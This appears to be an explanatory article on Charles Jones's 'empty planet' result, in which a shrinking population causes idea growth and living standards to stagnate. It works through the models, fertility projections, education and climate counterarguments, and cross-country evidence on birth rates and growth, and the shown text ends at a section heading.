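# The empty planet result: population decline, economic growth, and AI as a substitute for people

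## Why growth theory ties living standards to the number of people

The empty planet result is a prediction from the theory of economic growth that if the population falls generation after generation, the flow of new ideas dries up and living standards level off while the population slowly disappears. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, derived it in a paper that first circulated in 2020 (Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*). Economists had mostly built their growth models around a constant or growing population, which fits the historical record well enough. Jones put a shrinking population into the same models. This change matters so much because of the role population plays in them.

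### Nonrival ideas

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use gets in the way of another's. Giving a million workers a computer each requires building a million computers. Each dose of a Covid-19 vaccine is rival too, but the vaccine's design, once somebody has worked it out, can be used for any number of doses. Economists call knowledge like this a nonrival idea. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, uses the vaccine as an example and prefers the phrase "infinitely usable". Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990 and received the Nobel Prize in Economics for it in 2018.

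If a country doubles its workers, machines and buildings, it can use its existing knowledge to double its output, but output per person stays the same. If its knowledge improves instead, every worker can use the improvement at once, so output per person rises, by the same percentage in a country of one million people as in a country of a hundred million. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person.

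The other half of the argument is that people find the ideas. More people searching means more ideas, and more ideas make each person richer. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) remarked that each link seems obvious, but the conclusion that income per person depends on the number of people is much less intuitive.

### The model

Jones strips all this down to two equations:

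Y = A^σ × N

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here Y is total output, N is the number of people, and A is the stock of ideas. Dividing the first equation by N gives output per person, y = A^σ, with no N in it. The exponent σ (sigma) measures how strongly ideas affect output. Since nobody can count ideas directly, economists usually set σ to 1, which makes A a measure of productivity.

The second equation is the idea production function. The constant α (alpha) measures the overall productivity of the search for ideas. λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers at one time increases what they find. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the ideas they find. If λ is lower, doubling the number yields less than twice as many ideas because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, the same number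 of people add a smaller percentage to the stock of ideas as that stock grows.

Everyone in this model both makes goods and comes up with ideas. If a fixed share of people did all the research instead, that share would just become part of α. A *rising* share would make a difference, but it can't rise forever.

In the simplest version, β = 0 and λ = 1, so the growth rate of ideas is α × N. A constant population then produces a constant growth rate forever, and living standards rise exponentially. This is the endogenous growth model, which Romer and others developed around 1990. Awkwardly, it also implies that the growth rate should keep rising if the population grows, because doubling the number of people looking for ideas doubles the growth rate.

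Growth in the United States has not sped up as the number of researchers has risen. American income per person has stayed close to a path of 2 percent growth a year for about 150 years. In the figures that Jones presents, US research employment grew 3.2 percent a year between 1981 and 2002, nearly doubling, but the growth rate did not double. In his favourite example, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as at the start.

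A positive β gives the semi-endogenous growth model, which Jones introduced in 1995. With a constant population, growth slows as the stock of ideas builds up, but it never stops. Solving the equation shows that A rises without limit, while its growth rate falls from a starting value g to g / (1 + βgt) after t years. With β = 3 and growth starting at 1 percent a year, the rate falls to 0.25 percent after a century.

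With a growing population, steady growth is possible again. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, N^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so that the extra searchers just make up for the extra difficulty. If the population grows at a rate n, this requires ideas to grow at λn/β, and income per person then grows at

γ × n, where γ = λσ/β.

The economy moves toward this rate on its own. If ideas grow faster than λn/β, finding new ones becomes harder faster than population growth can offset, and growth slows. If they grow more slowly, growth speeds up. Jones calls γ (gamma) the overall degree of increasing returns. Along the steady path, the *level* of income per person is also proportional to N^γ, so living standards rise with population.

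Jones estimates γ using a 2020 paper in which he, Nicholas Bloom and two others compared research effort with research results in a range of case studies. Their estimates put β at about 3 if λ is 1, and at about 2 if λ is 0.75. Either way, γ is roughly one third. With a β of 3, keeping up the same growth rate after productivity has doubled takes eight times as many people. With a γ of one third, a population growing at 1 percent a year sustains growth in income per person of only about a third of a percent a year.

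That is far below 2 percent, and Jones attributes the gap to one-off gains. In his accounting for the United States since the 1950s, population growth supplied 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent, rising research effort 0.7 and better education 0.5. The rest came from a larger share of people in work and a better use of talent and resources. None of these other sources can continue indefinitely, so over a long enough horizon only population growth remains. The accounting doesn't test the theory, because calculating population's share requires assuming a value of γ, and Jones warns that the contribution of research effort is more uncertain than his chart suggests. It does show that the theory's "long run" is longer than the seventy years the data cover.

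### Why a shrinking population became a live question

World population was long expected to level off at eight or ten billion. In *Empty Planet* (2019), the pollster Darrell Bricker and the journalist John Ibbitson drew on demographic research to argue that it would eventually fall. Jones named his result after their book.

The argument rests on the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have if she went through life at today's birth rates. In a rich country, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population constant. Two children replace two parents, and the small excess is needed because some children die before having children of their own and slightly more boys are born than girls. The global figure is nearer 2.2, mainly because child mortality is higher in poor countries.

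World fertility has fallen from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2, and two thirds of people now live in a country below replacement, according to Geruso and Spears (2026) in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. The world may have just fallen below replacement too. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, put global fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19, compared with 2.23 in the United Nations' projections. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026), a news summary of their paper, reports their caution that the two estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child, less than the possible error in the statistics, so nobody can name the exact year when fertility crosses the replacement level.

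More surprisingly, countries that are not rich now have fertility rates that until recently only rich countries had. The same summary gives 2025 rates of 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and about 1.5 in Brazil and Mexico. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that parents in 37 countries with recent data had about 1.65 million fewer children than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent.

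The UN has been lowering its population projections. Its 2019 projections had 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. The current edition, the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084 and a decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80 percent probability of a peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak much sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056.

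*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) compares the main projections of world fertility in 2100, all of which are below replacement. The UN projects about 1.8 births per woman. The Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic research institute in Vienna, projects about 1.7 and a population of 9.9 billion, and the Global Burden of Disease project, a health-statistics programme, projects 1.59. The forecasters disagree mainly about whether very low fertility recovers, and the UN's method has some recovery built into it.

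There is little historical evidence for that assumption. Ciganda and colleagues count 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its low point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. Part of the earlier rebound was due to timing, because when women postpone having children, the yearly rate dips and then recovers even if they end up with the same number. Geruso and Spears measure the number of children women have over their whole lives, and find that where this has fallen low, it has not rebounded.

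### From births to a rate of decline

Jones's equations use a yearly rate of population decline, written η (eta), which can be calculated from the fertility rate. At 1.6 children per woman and a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is 1.6/2.1, or 76 percent, as large as the last. Over a 30-year generation, that is a decline of about 0.9 percent a year. In general, η is the natural logarithm of the ratio of replacement fertility to actual fertility, divided by the length of a generation in years.

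| Children per woman | Next generation smaller by | η, per year | Population halves in | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 14% | 0.5% | 135 years | World in 2100, UN projection |
| 1.6 | 24% | 0.9% | 76 years | World in 2100, Global Burden of Disease projection |
| 1.4 | 33% | 1.4% | 51 years | UN assumption for 2100 in countries already past their peak |
| 0.8 | 62% | 3.2% | 22 years | South Korea now |

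A population settles into these rates if fertility stays constant and nobody migrates. The actual population takes longer to adjust because the large generations born decades ago are still having children, so world population can keep growing for another thirty years after fertility falls below the replacement level.

### Whose population counts

Ideas can be used across borders, so Jones takes N to be the total population of all the countries that produce them, and suggests that this may eventually mean everyone in the world. Japan's population is already falling, but the model doesn't imply that Japanese growth must stop, because Japanese firms can use ideas from California or Shenzhen. For the same reason, a country with many children would still be affected if the search for ideas slowed everywhere else.

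For now, only part of the world's population contributes much to new ideas. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan put together, but in 1970 both were too poor and too far from the technological frontier to add much to the world's stock of ideas. China now adds a good deal and India is starting to, so the number of people searching for ideas could keep rising for decades even as world population growth slows to zero. But the countries that produce most of the world's ideas already have fertility below replacement, whatever the exact year in which the world as a whole falls below it. Fertility is below 2 in China, India and every wealthy country except Israel, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level*.

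## What Jones's model shows when the population shrinks

In both models, Jones assumes that the population, N, falls at a steady rate η, so after t years it equals today's population times e^(−ηt). At a decline of 1 percent a year, eight billion people become about three billion after a century and about 54 million after five centuries.

### Why the stock of ideas has a ceiling

The endogenous model is the easier of the two. Its growth rate of ideas shrinks in the same proportion as the population. If growth is g today, it is g × e^(−ηt) after t years. Adding up these growth rates over the whole future gives g/η. The sum is finite even though it has no last year, because each year adds less than the year before by a fixed proportion. Income per person therefore never rises above

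exp(g/η)

times today's level. With g and η both at 1 percent, that is 2.7 times.

In the semi-endogenous model ideas also get harder to find, which lowers the ceiling. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A^β shows that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to N^λ. These yearly additions shrink at the rate λη, so they too have a finite sum, and income per person levels off at

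(1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

times today's level. With g and η at 1 percent again, the two sets of estimates for β and λ give 1.6 and 1.9 times today's income.

We can also understand both ceilings by adding up the years people have left to search for ideas. If the population falls by 1 percent a year forever, the total from now on equals the years today's population would supply in one century if it stayed constant. At 0.5 percent a year, the total equals two centuries' worth. When λ is 1, the ceiling is the income that a constant population would reach at the end of that time.

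The table gives the productivity ceilings and the time it takes to get halfway to them from the present level, when growth starts at 1 percent a year.

| Model | Population decline per year | Ceiling, as a multiple of today's income | Years to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous (β = 0, λ = 1) | 1% | 2.7 | 97 |
| Endogenous (β = 0, λ = 1) | 0.5% | 7.4 | 252 |
| Semi-endogenous (β = 3, λ = 1) | 1% | 1.6 | 49 |
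| Semi-endogenous (β = 3, λ = 1) | 0.5% | 1.9 | 86 |
| Semi-endogenous (β = 2, λ = 0.75) | 1% | 1.9 | 73 |
| Semi-endogenous (β = 2, λ = 0.75) | 0.5% | 2.5 | 133 |

Jones gives halfway times of 85 to 133 years for the semi-endogenous model and about 250 for the endogenous one. He presents them beside his example of a 1 percent decline, but his formulas give those times only for a decline of 0.5 percent. At 1 percent, the slowdown comes much sooner.

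The ceilings depend on g and η only through their ratio. An economy that starts at 2 percent growth and loses 1 percent of its people a year has the same ceiling as one that starts at 1 percent and loses half a percent.

### A small population and a shrinking one

Income has no ceiling if the population stays constant, even at a small size. Suppose the world shrank to a tenth of its present population and then stopped shrinking. With β = 3 and λ = 1, income growth that would otherwise start at 1 percent a year would start at 0.1 percent and slow from there. Income would take 1,000 years to reach 1.6 times its starting level and some 2,300 years to double. In a world that keeps losing 1 percent of its people a year, income never exceeds 1.6 times its starting level. So in the very long run, whether fertility ever returns to the replacement level matters more than how far the population falls.

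There is an exception in Romer's original model, where firms pay for research out of what they expect to sell. If the population is too small, the market is too small to reward anyone for inventing, and research stops. This can't happen in Jones's version, where everyone has ideas.

These results assume that knowledge is never lost. If a fixed percentage of it disappeared every year, a constant population would eventually find only enough new ideas to replace the lost ones, and its income would level off too. A shrinking population would find too few to replace them, and its living standards would decline. Jones calls this "an even more dire outcome", though he thinks modern ways of storing knowledge may prevent it. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave a historical example. The technology of Tasmania's inhabitants declined over thousands of years, and the small population of nearby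 Flinders Island died out. Kremer doubted that such losses matter much for the world as a whole.

The ceiling also requires the population to decline for centuries. Jones describes his paper as a study of one force rather than a prediction. Medicine might reduce mortality enough for the population to grow despite low fertility. Groups with many children might become the majority; Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has had fertility rates above seven in recent decades. AI might also find ideas in place of people.

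### More capital or more education per person

When a population shrinks but its machines and buildings remain, each remaining person has more capital to work with. Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida published a model in 2017 in which this alone keeps income per person growing. Jones replies that their model has no depreciation, so the machines never wear out. If machines do wear out, capital per person rises indefinitely only if the population falls faster than capital depreciates. Capital loses 3 to 5 percent or more of its value each year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent. South Korea's present fertility implies a decline of 3.2 percent a year, which is still only at the low end of the range for depreciation.

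Even a rapid population decline might not raise income per person for long. If capital is a poor enough substitute for labour, an unlimited amount of it per person still yields a limited income. Jones makes the same point about land and natural resources by asking whether a Robinson Crusoe with the whole earth to herself would be very rich.

Education is a more serious candidate for offsetting population decline. Fewer researchers could find just as many ideas if each became better at it, and parents with fewer children can spend more on each child's schooling. Jones answers this in a footnote. Let h be the average person's skill, so that the input to research is h × N. Suppose that people who spend a fixed share of their time learning add to their skill in proportion to h^ψ, while some skill is lost at a constant rate. If the exponent ψ (psi) is below 1, skill levels off and cannot make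 up for a population that keeps falling. If ψ is above 1, skill explodes and growth becomes faster than exponential. Skill grows at a steady rate only if ψ is exactly 1.

Jones finds that exact value hard to believe. Children start school knowing nothing, whatever their parents knew. Skill could grow forever only if sixteen years of school added more to each generation than to the one before, and studies of individual earnings have not found such rising returns.

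Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira study what education could do in *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?* (2022). They replace the number of people in Jones's equations with total human capital, meaning the number of people times their average skill. In the version they consider realistic, ideas keep growing as long as average skill rises faster than the population falls. Average skill in the United States has risen 0.534 percent a year over the past seventy years. If that continued while the population fell 1 percent a year, total human capital would shrink, and technology would level off at about 2.2 times its present level. Income per person would still grow about half a percent a year, because each worker would keep getting more skilled.

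This result depends on skill growing at a constant rate forever, which is the ψ = 1 case that Jones rejects. The 0.534 percent figure also comes from decades when Americans' years of schooling were rising, and Jones counts that rise among the one-off sources of growth. Boikos and colleagues leave the possibility of an upper limit on human capital to future work.

Other models let families decide how much to invest in education. Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues (2024), in *Human Capital-based Growth with Depopulation and Class-size Effects*, describe a model by Feichtinger and coauthors that adds this choice to Jones's. Fewer starting points then lead to the Empty Planet, and for some reasonable parameter values none do. They also report that Holger Strulik, whose *Long-Run Economic Growth Despite Population Decline* appeared in 2024, obtains lasting growth even with decreasing returns to education.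 This challenges the footnote more directly, because decreasing returns there stop skill from growing.

Bucci and Prettner (2019), in *Endogenous education and the reversal in the relationship*, show that population growth can even slow technological progress if having more children sufficiently reduces the education each one gets. In *Endogenous Depopulation and Economic Growth*, a 2025 working paper from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, parents choose between having more children and educating each one more, and growth can continue under certain conditions while the population falls. But including education in a model doesn't guarantee that growth continues. In Yi and Zhou (2025), *The Child Quantity-Quality Trade-Off and Endogenous R&D in Economic Growth*, parents face the same trade-off and firms choose how much research to do, yet the economy goes through a prosperous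 phase and an ageing phase and then stagnates.

The available measurements favour Jones. In *Does human capital compensate for population decline?*, Siskova, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) estimate that extra education and health spending on each child makes up for only part of the fall in births. Bucci and colleagues report that, in these estimates, human capital per person rises by about 0.12 percent when fertility falls by 1 percent, and by less in countries whose populations are already shrinking. At that rate, a fall from 2.1 to 1.6 children per woman would make the next generation 24 percent smaller and its members only about 3 percent more skilled. The optimistic models could still be right, since their predictions concern the very long run, but education would have to respond to falling fertility much more strongly than it has so far.

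### How delay leads to the Empty Planet

Up to this point Jones has simply assumed the decline. In the second half of the paper he lets parents choose how many children to have. Each person divides their time between working and raising children, and cares about consumption, c, and about the number of their descendants, N. In the version he mainly uses, a family's welfare in a given year is

log c + ε log N

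where ε (epsilon) is the weight on descendants. He sets it at 0.26, so that a family values 1 percent more descendants as much as 0.26 percent more consumption. If ε is low enough, parents choose too few children to replace the people who die, and the population shrinks.

These parents don't take into account that their children will have ideas. One family's children add almost nothing to the ideas the family itself can use, and everyone else benefits without compensating the parents. Economists call this an externality. Because of it, parents have fewer children than would be best for all families together.

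Jones compares the parents' choice with that of an imaginary planner who maximises the welfare of a family line and, unlike the parents, counts the ideas that additional people produce. The choices differ because the parents and the planner place different values on the population, measured in years of one person's consumption. In his calibration, parents value it at about 23 years. If people did nothing except raise children, the birth rate would be 4.9 percent. Subtracting the death rate of 1.1 percent and 1/23, or about 4.3 percent, gives population growth of −0.5 percent a year, which Jones chose to match recent fertility in Europe, Japan and the United States.

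In the planner's best long-run outcome, the Expanding Cosmos, the ideas raise the value of the population to about 38 years, and the last term falls to 2.6 percent. The population grows by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent. With 30-year generations, that population growth corresponds to about three children per woman. People spend 46 percent of their time raising children, compared with an eighth when parents decide for themselves.

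However, the extra value the planner puts on people depends on how fast ideas are growing. When ideas hardly grow, another child adds few new ideas relative to the existing stock. As idea growth approaches zero, this extra value disappears, and the planner chooses the same shrinking population as the parents do. The Empty Planet is therefore a possible long-run outcome for the planner too.

The starting point decides between the two outcomes. Jones tracks it with a ratio he calls knowledge per person, x = A^β / N^λ. The ratio is the inverse of the growth rate of ideas, so an x of 100 means growth of 1 percent a year and an x of 1,000 means 0.1 percent. It changes according to

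dx/dt = β − λnx

where n is the population growth rate. If the planner takes over when x is 100 or 400, the economy ends up in the Expanding Cosmos. The threshold is at x = 1,020, where productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1 percent a year. Beyond it, the planner's population growth is too slow to stop x from rising. The higher x gets, the less new ideas are worth and the fewer children the planner wants, until at around x = 1,600 the planner too lets the population shrink. From there, income per person rises by a further 31 percent and then stagnates.

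"Waiting too long" in this model means waiting for more than two centuries. With β = 2, λ = 0.75 and a population falling by 0.5 percent a year, the equation becomes dx/dt = 2 + 0.00375x. If productivity growth starts at 1 percent, x reaches the threshold of 1,020 after about 240 years, or about 260 if growth starts at 2 percent. By then the population has fallen to less than a third of its original size, while income in the economy that started at 1 percent has roughly doubled.

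"Trap" is also a slightly misleading word. The equations allow recovery after the threshold, because a high enough birth rate would still bring x down and speed up growth. But the planner decides that the result isn't worth the time people would have to spend raising children.

That decision depends heavily on the assumptions. If ideas matter less or are harder to find, so that γ is lower, the Expanding Cosmos has slower growth and the threshold comes earlier. If γ is low enough, the two merge and disappear, and the planner heads for the Empty Planet from any starting point. The preference parameter θ (theta), which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer, matters as much. Jones uses θ = 1, partly because it makes the mathematics far simpler. Both long-run outcomes still exist at θ = 0.7. At θ = 1.5, well within the range economists commonly use, the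 Expanding Cosmos doesn't exist unless γ is much higher than the estimated one third, such as 1. There is also no trap if parents left to themselves have enough children to keep the population growing.

People can disagree about what "best" means when population size is one of the choices. A planner who valued future generations directly, and not only through their ancestors' concern for them, would want more children than Jones's planner does. Jones also cites idea-based models in which the best fertility rate is lower than the one parents choose.

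### Whether stagnation at a higher income matters

Sam Kortum, a Yale economist who developed one of the early semi-endogenous models, discussed the paper at the Hoover Institution in June 2022. Imagining the last million people on earth made him wistful, but he wasn't sure he cared if they were "only 2.7 times richer than us". A smaller population would also put less stress on the planet. The world hardly uses the talent of the people already alive, so giving more of them the chance to invent would postpone the slowdown, even if it couldn't prevent it.

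Kortum's main objection is that, at a certain value of x, the planner is indifferent between a future of growth and one in which both technological change and the population approach zero. Anyone who finds the second future clearly worse should give the planner different preferences. Otherwise, he suggests, economists may need to rethink their aversion to slow growth. The objection doesn't affect the ceiling, which follows from the idea production function regardless of preferences, but it weakens the case for calling the planner's Empty Planet a failure.

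Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, argues that slow growth need not mean low welfare. A larger population produces both ideas and people faster, so each successive person may have much the same standard of living as in a smaller population, but at an earlier date. Jones's equations have this property when λ is 1, because the stock of ideas then depends only on the total number of years people have lived. The next hundred billion person-years would yield the same ideas whether they took one decade or five. On this view, a slower pace by itself makes nobody's life worse. A population that shrinks toward zero is different because the total number of person-years is finite, so the people who would have lived beyond that limit are never born.

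## Spears and Geruso's case that fewer people mean less progress, and the evidence

In *After the Spike: Population, Progress, and the Case for People* (2025), Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, argue that the world should aim to stabilise its population. They object to depopulation both for the sake of the people who would never be born and because everyone else would lose what those people would have contributed. Jones's mechanism supports only part of their argument. The rest depends on how long low fertility lasts, what a large population makes possible, how little a smaller one would help the climate, and whether it is good in itself for more people to live good lives.

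### The population after the peak

The "spike" is the shape of the human population on a chart covering thousands of years: a steep rise, a peak and, if fertility stays low, a steep fall. In their 2023 chapter *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears draw it using births per year, which peaked in 2014. They assume that the world follows the UN's projection until 2100 and that fertility in every country then converges to the same low rate.

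| Children per woman | Where fertility is about this now | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2240 | 2280 |

For comparison, there were about 140 million births in 2022, and the last time there were only 10 million a year was around 800 BCE. About 120 billion people have been born so far. If women averaged 1.66 children, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. Geruso and Spears worry that a few centuries of decline would leave so few people that a disaster could kill them all, though they don't expect the decline itself to continue until only one couple is left.

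The arithmetic is not in dispute, so this part of the argument depends on whether fertility stays below replacement. Spears and Geruso find that low lifetime fertility has never rebounded in any of the 27 countries covered. They also cite the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who estimate a 90 percent chance that world fertility remains below replacement until 2300.

Jones left open whether groups with many children could eventually become the majority. Geruso and Spears think this is unlikely to help in time, because fertility is falling in those groups too and many of their children adopt the habits of the wider society. They cite an estimate that such differences between families raise average fertility by only about 4 percent in populations with fewer than three children per woman.

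### Ideas, specialisation and market size

Geruso and Spears give three economic reasons why a larger population should be richer per person. One is Jones's mechanism, in which more people find more ideas. Another is specialisation. A world with far fewer people would have fewer molecular biologists, and each would have to cover more of the subject. Geruso and Spears doubt anyone can be sure such a world would have developed mRNA vaccines in time for Covid.

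The remaining reason is fixed costs, which stay the same however many people benefit. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and treats a disease that affects one person in 100,000. With eight billion people in the world, 80,000 patients share the cost, at $12,500 each. With 800 million, 8,000 patients share it, at $125,000 each, and companies may decide the drug isn't worth developing. This market-size effect depends on the number of customers rather than the number of researchers. Some evidence for it comes from a 2004 study by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, cited by the economics blogger Noah Smith, which found that population growth increases innovation in medicines.

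Governments face fixed costs too. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same whether it threatens ten billion people or ten million. If both populations were equally rich per person, a tax of 0.1 percent on the larger one would raise twice as much as a tax of 50 percent on the smaller.

In Jones's model, a shrinking population keeps the living standards it has reached. If income also depends on how many people are alive to specialise and share costs, living standards would eventually fall. Geruso and Spears don't estimate by how much.

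### Whether fewer people would help the climate

A smaller population emits less carbon, other things equal, but the decline would come too late to help the climate much. Low fertility takes decades to shrink a population, and governments aim to eliminate most emissions sooner than that. A version of this argument broadcast by WUSF (2025) compared population to "a large ship slow to turn". Even if population peaks around 2056, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, the decline would begin after 2050, the Biden administration's target date for net-zero emissions in the United States.

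Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, a working paper that Spears also co-wrote, begin with a simple calculation. If emissions per person fall at a rate d, population grows at a rate g, and the world now emits E₀ a year, then total future emissions are

E₀ / (d − g).

If emissions per person fall by 1.8 percent a year and population falls by 0.2 percent, future emissions will total 50 years' worth at today's rate. If population stays constant, they will total about 56 years' worth. Past emissions also amount to roughly 50 years' worth, so stopping the population decline raises the all-time total, which determines the warming, by less than 6 percent.

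For a fuller comparison, they adapt DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy. On one path, population follows the UN's 2022 projection to 2100 and fertility then settles at 1.66 children per woman. On the other, fertility in every low-fertility country jumps to replacement level immediately, and world population levels off at about 13.5 billion. They deliberately chose this unrealistic jump to make the climate effect of more people as large as possible. Even so, the two populations differ by less than 10 percent until 2080. By 2200 the stable population is 90 percent larger, but warming reaches 4.25°C instead of 4.17°C. If the world cuts emissions much more slowly, that difference in warming grows from 0.08°C to 0.47°C.

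By 2100 the stable population is about 3 percent more productive than the shrinking one, and by 2200 more than 10 percent. The stable population also has higher long-run income per person in all 192 versions of the model that the authors tried, even after subtracting climate damage. Its income per person is lower for the first few decades, though, because the additional children need support before they can work.

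The climate result is robust because it depends mainly on timing. The productivity gain is an assumption, because Budolfson and colleagues put Jones's idea production function into DICE, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1. They also let α change over time so that productivity follows DICE's existing forecast of nearly sixfold growth by 2200. Their model can therefore be used to estimate how much population alters growth, but not to test whether growth would stop. In their shrinking-population scenario, the world still has about seven billion people in 2200, so most of the depopulation would come after the comparison ends.

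The model also leaves out land and other resources in limited supply, which more people would have to share. Henderson, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure*, find that projected population growth reduces incomes by more than climate change does, even under the most extreme widely used climate scenario. Their finding doesn't affect the temperature comparison, but it weakens the conclusion that a larger population would be richer.

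Kuruc (2026), another co-author of the DICE study, argues that protecting the environment depends on policy, ingenuity and public money, and that a shrinking, ageing population makes none of these easier to find. The Economic Strategy Group's (2026) summary of his essay notes that a larger tax base makes it easier to pay for new technology, which is again an argument about fixed costs. Removing carbon already in the air is one such cost. In a scenario where, from 2150, the world removes more carbon than it emits, Budolfson and colleagues find that the world with the larger population becomes cooler than the one with the smaller population about 60 years later.

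### Why stabilise, and why now

Someone who thinks that more good lives are better has a reason to regret depopulation even if it never harms living standards. Geruso and Spears hold this view but set it aside in their chapter and argue from economics. Philosophers often worry that valuing larger populations means accepting a huge population of people who are barely happy. Geruso and Spears reply that if larger populations are also richer per person, we don't have to choose between more lives and better lives.

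Spears and Geruso want the population to stabilise, not to grow forever. Jones's model gives some support for this, because income in a constant population can rise without limit, though its growth slows. But the media scholar Dave Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a critical review of their book, points out that their arguments equally support a massive increase. He is right about the logic, because Jones's planner prefers a growing population to a constant one, and additional good lives still have value once births match deaths.

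Karpf's best argument is that low fertility is less urgent than climate change. Carbon emitted today makes the climate problem harder for later generations, but low fertility today doesn't stop them from having larger families. He also doubts that anyone can forecast family size a century ahead. For example, decades of decline might leave so much empty housing by 2175 that people would choose to have slightly more children.

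Jones's model mostly supports Karpf on this point. In the model, ideas are never lost, growth picks up again if the population recovers, and even the planner's point of no return is more than two centuries away. Geruso and Spears reply that low fertility may become harder to reverse as people and institutions get used to it. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for fifty years without recovering. Geruso and Spears also say that no government knows how to raise fertility back to replacement, so researchers should start looking for ways to do so long before they are needed. Their argument is a good reason to fund research now, but a weaker reason to treat depopulation as a present crisis.

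Karpf thinks governments should leave people's reproductive choices alone, and worries that politicians will use the book to justify policies Spears and Geruso would hate. Spears and Geruso also reject coercion, which they think has historically done terrible harm with little lasting effect on fertility. Karpf points out that Elon Musk, a prominent advocate of higher birth rates, gave $10 million to support their research. The DICE study also acknowledges support from Musk's foundation.

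### Birth rates and income since 1950

The strongest evidence against pessimism about falling birth rates comes from *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares countries' birth rates in 1950 (births per 100 people) with growth in GDP per working-age adult from 1970 to 2020. The twenty-year gap gives the babies time to reach working age. It adjusts for each country's income and its numbers of younger and older adults in 1970.

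Countries with lower birth rates grew faster. The paper's headline estimate is that a birth rate one percentage point lower goes with 26.8 percent higher GDP per working-age adult. That figure is a difference in logarithms, so the actual increase is about 31 percent. NBER's summary of the paper, *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), reports a separate estimate of 23 log points, or about 26 percent. Both estimates use the same basic controls, but the second comes from a table limited to the same 107 countries throughout, and the difference in sample probably explains the gap.

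Total GDP shows almost no relationship with birth rates, which would mean the gain per worker made up for having fewer workers. But the estimate is imprecise. For a birth rate one point lower, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 percent lower total GDP to about 30 percent higher.

The authors find a similar pattern across 722 US commuting zones, areas in which most residents both live and work. Zones where the birth rate was one point lower in 1940 had wages 15 log points higher by 2020, after adjusting for workers' age, sex, race and education. With all the controls included, the gap falls to 7 log points but remains clearly different from zero.

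Their explanation is that when young workers are scarce, firms have more to gain from machines that do young workers' jobs. In their model, the effect on total output Y of a change in the number of young workers L is

d log Y / d log L = s × (1 − a/b)

where s is the share of output paid to young workers, a measures how strongly automation reduces the value of an additional young worker, and b measures how quickly the gains from further automation diminish. If a is larger than b, having fewer young workers *raises* total output. This may seem odd, since firms could have automated anyway. But the company that develops the machines captures only part of their benefit, so it develops too little technology to begin with, and scarcity pushes it closer to the best amount.

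The data fit this explanation reasonably well. A birth rate one point lower is followed, fifty years later, by about 16 percent fewer working-age adults, which by itself would reduce GDP by nearly 10 percent. But measured productivity rises by 15 log points, more than enough to compensate. Countries with lower birth rates also export more high-tech goods and have a larger share of patents in computing. The evidence on automation patents is weaker.

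Better education doesn't seem to explain the result. Across countries, lower birth rates go with fewer years of schooling, and across commuting zones the rise in college degrees accounts for only about 1.5 log points of the wage gain.

Acemoglu and colleagues use deaths in the Second World War to separate the effects of ageing from those of a smaller population. Civilian deaths occurred at all ages, while military deaths were mostly of young men. Across 31 countries, losing 1 percent of the population through civilian deaths was associated with income per person 3.6 log points lower in 1985, while losing 1 percent through military deaths was associated with income 9.1 log points higher. The paper's introduction describes the test as comparing total with military deaths and using income per worker, but the test compares civilian with military deaths and uses income per person.

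This suggests that a scarcity of young workers raises income, while a smaller population by itself may lower it. The evidence is weak, though, because the civilian estimate for the 31 countries isn't statistically different from zero. The comparison also adjusts only for income in 1935, so it doesn't account for postwar differences between countries. For example, Poland lost mostly civilians and then spent four decades under communism, while Germany lost mostly soldiers and most Germans then lived in a market economy.

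### Criticism of the study

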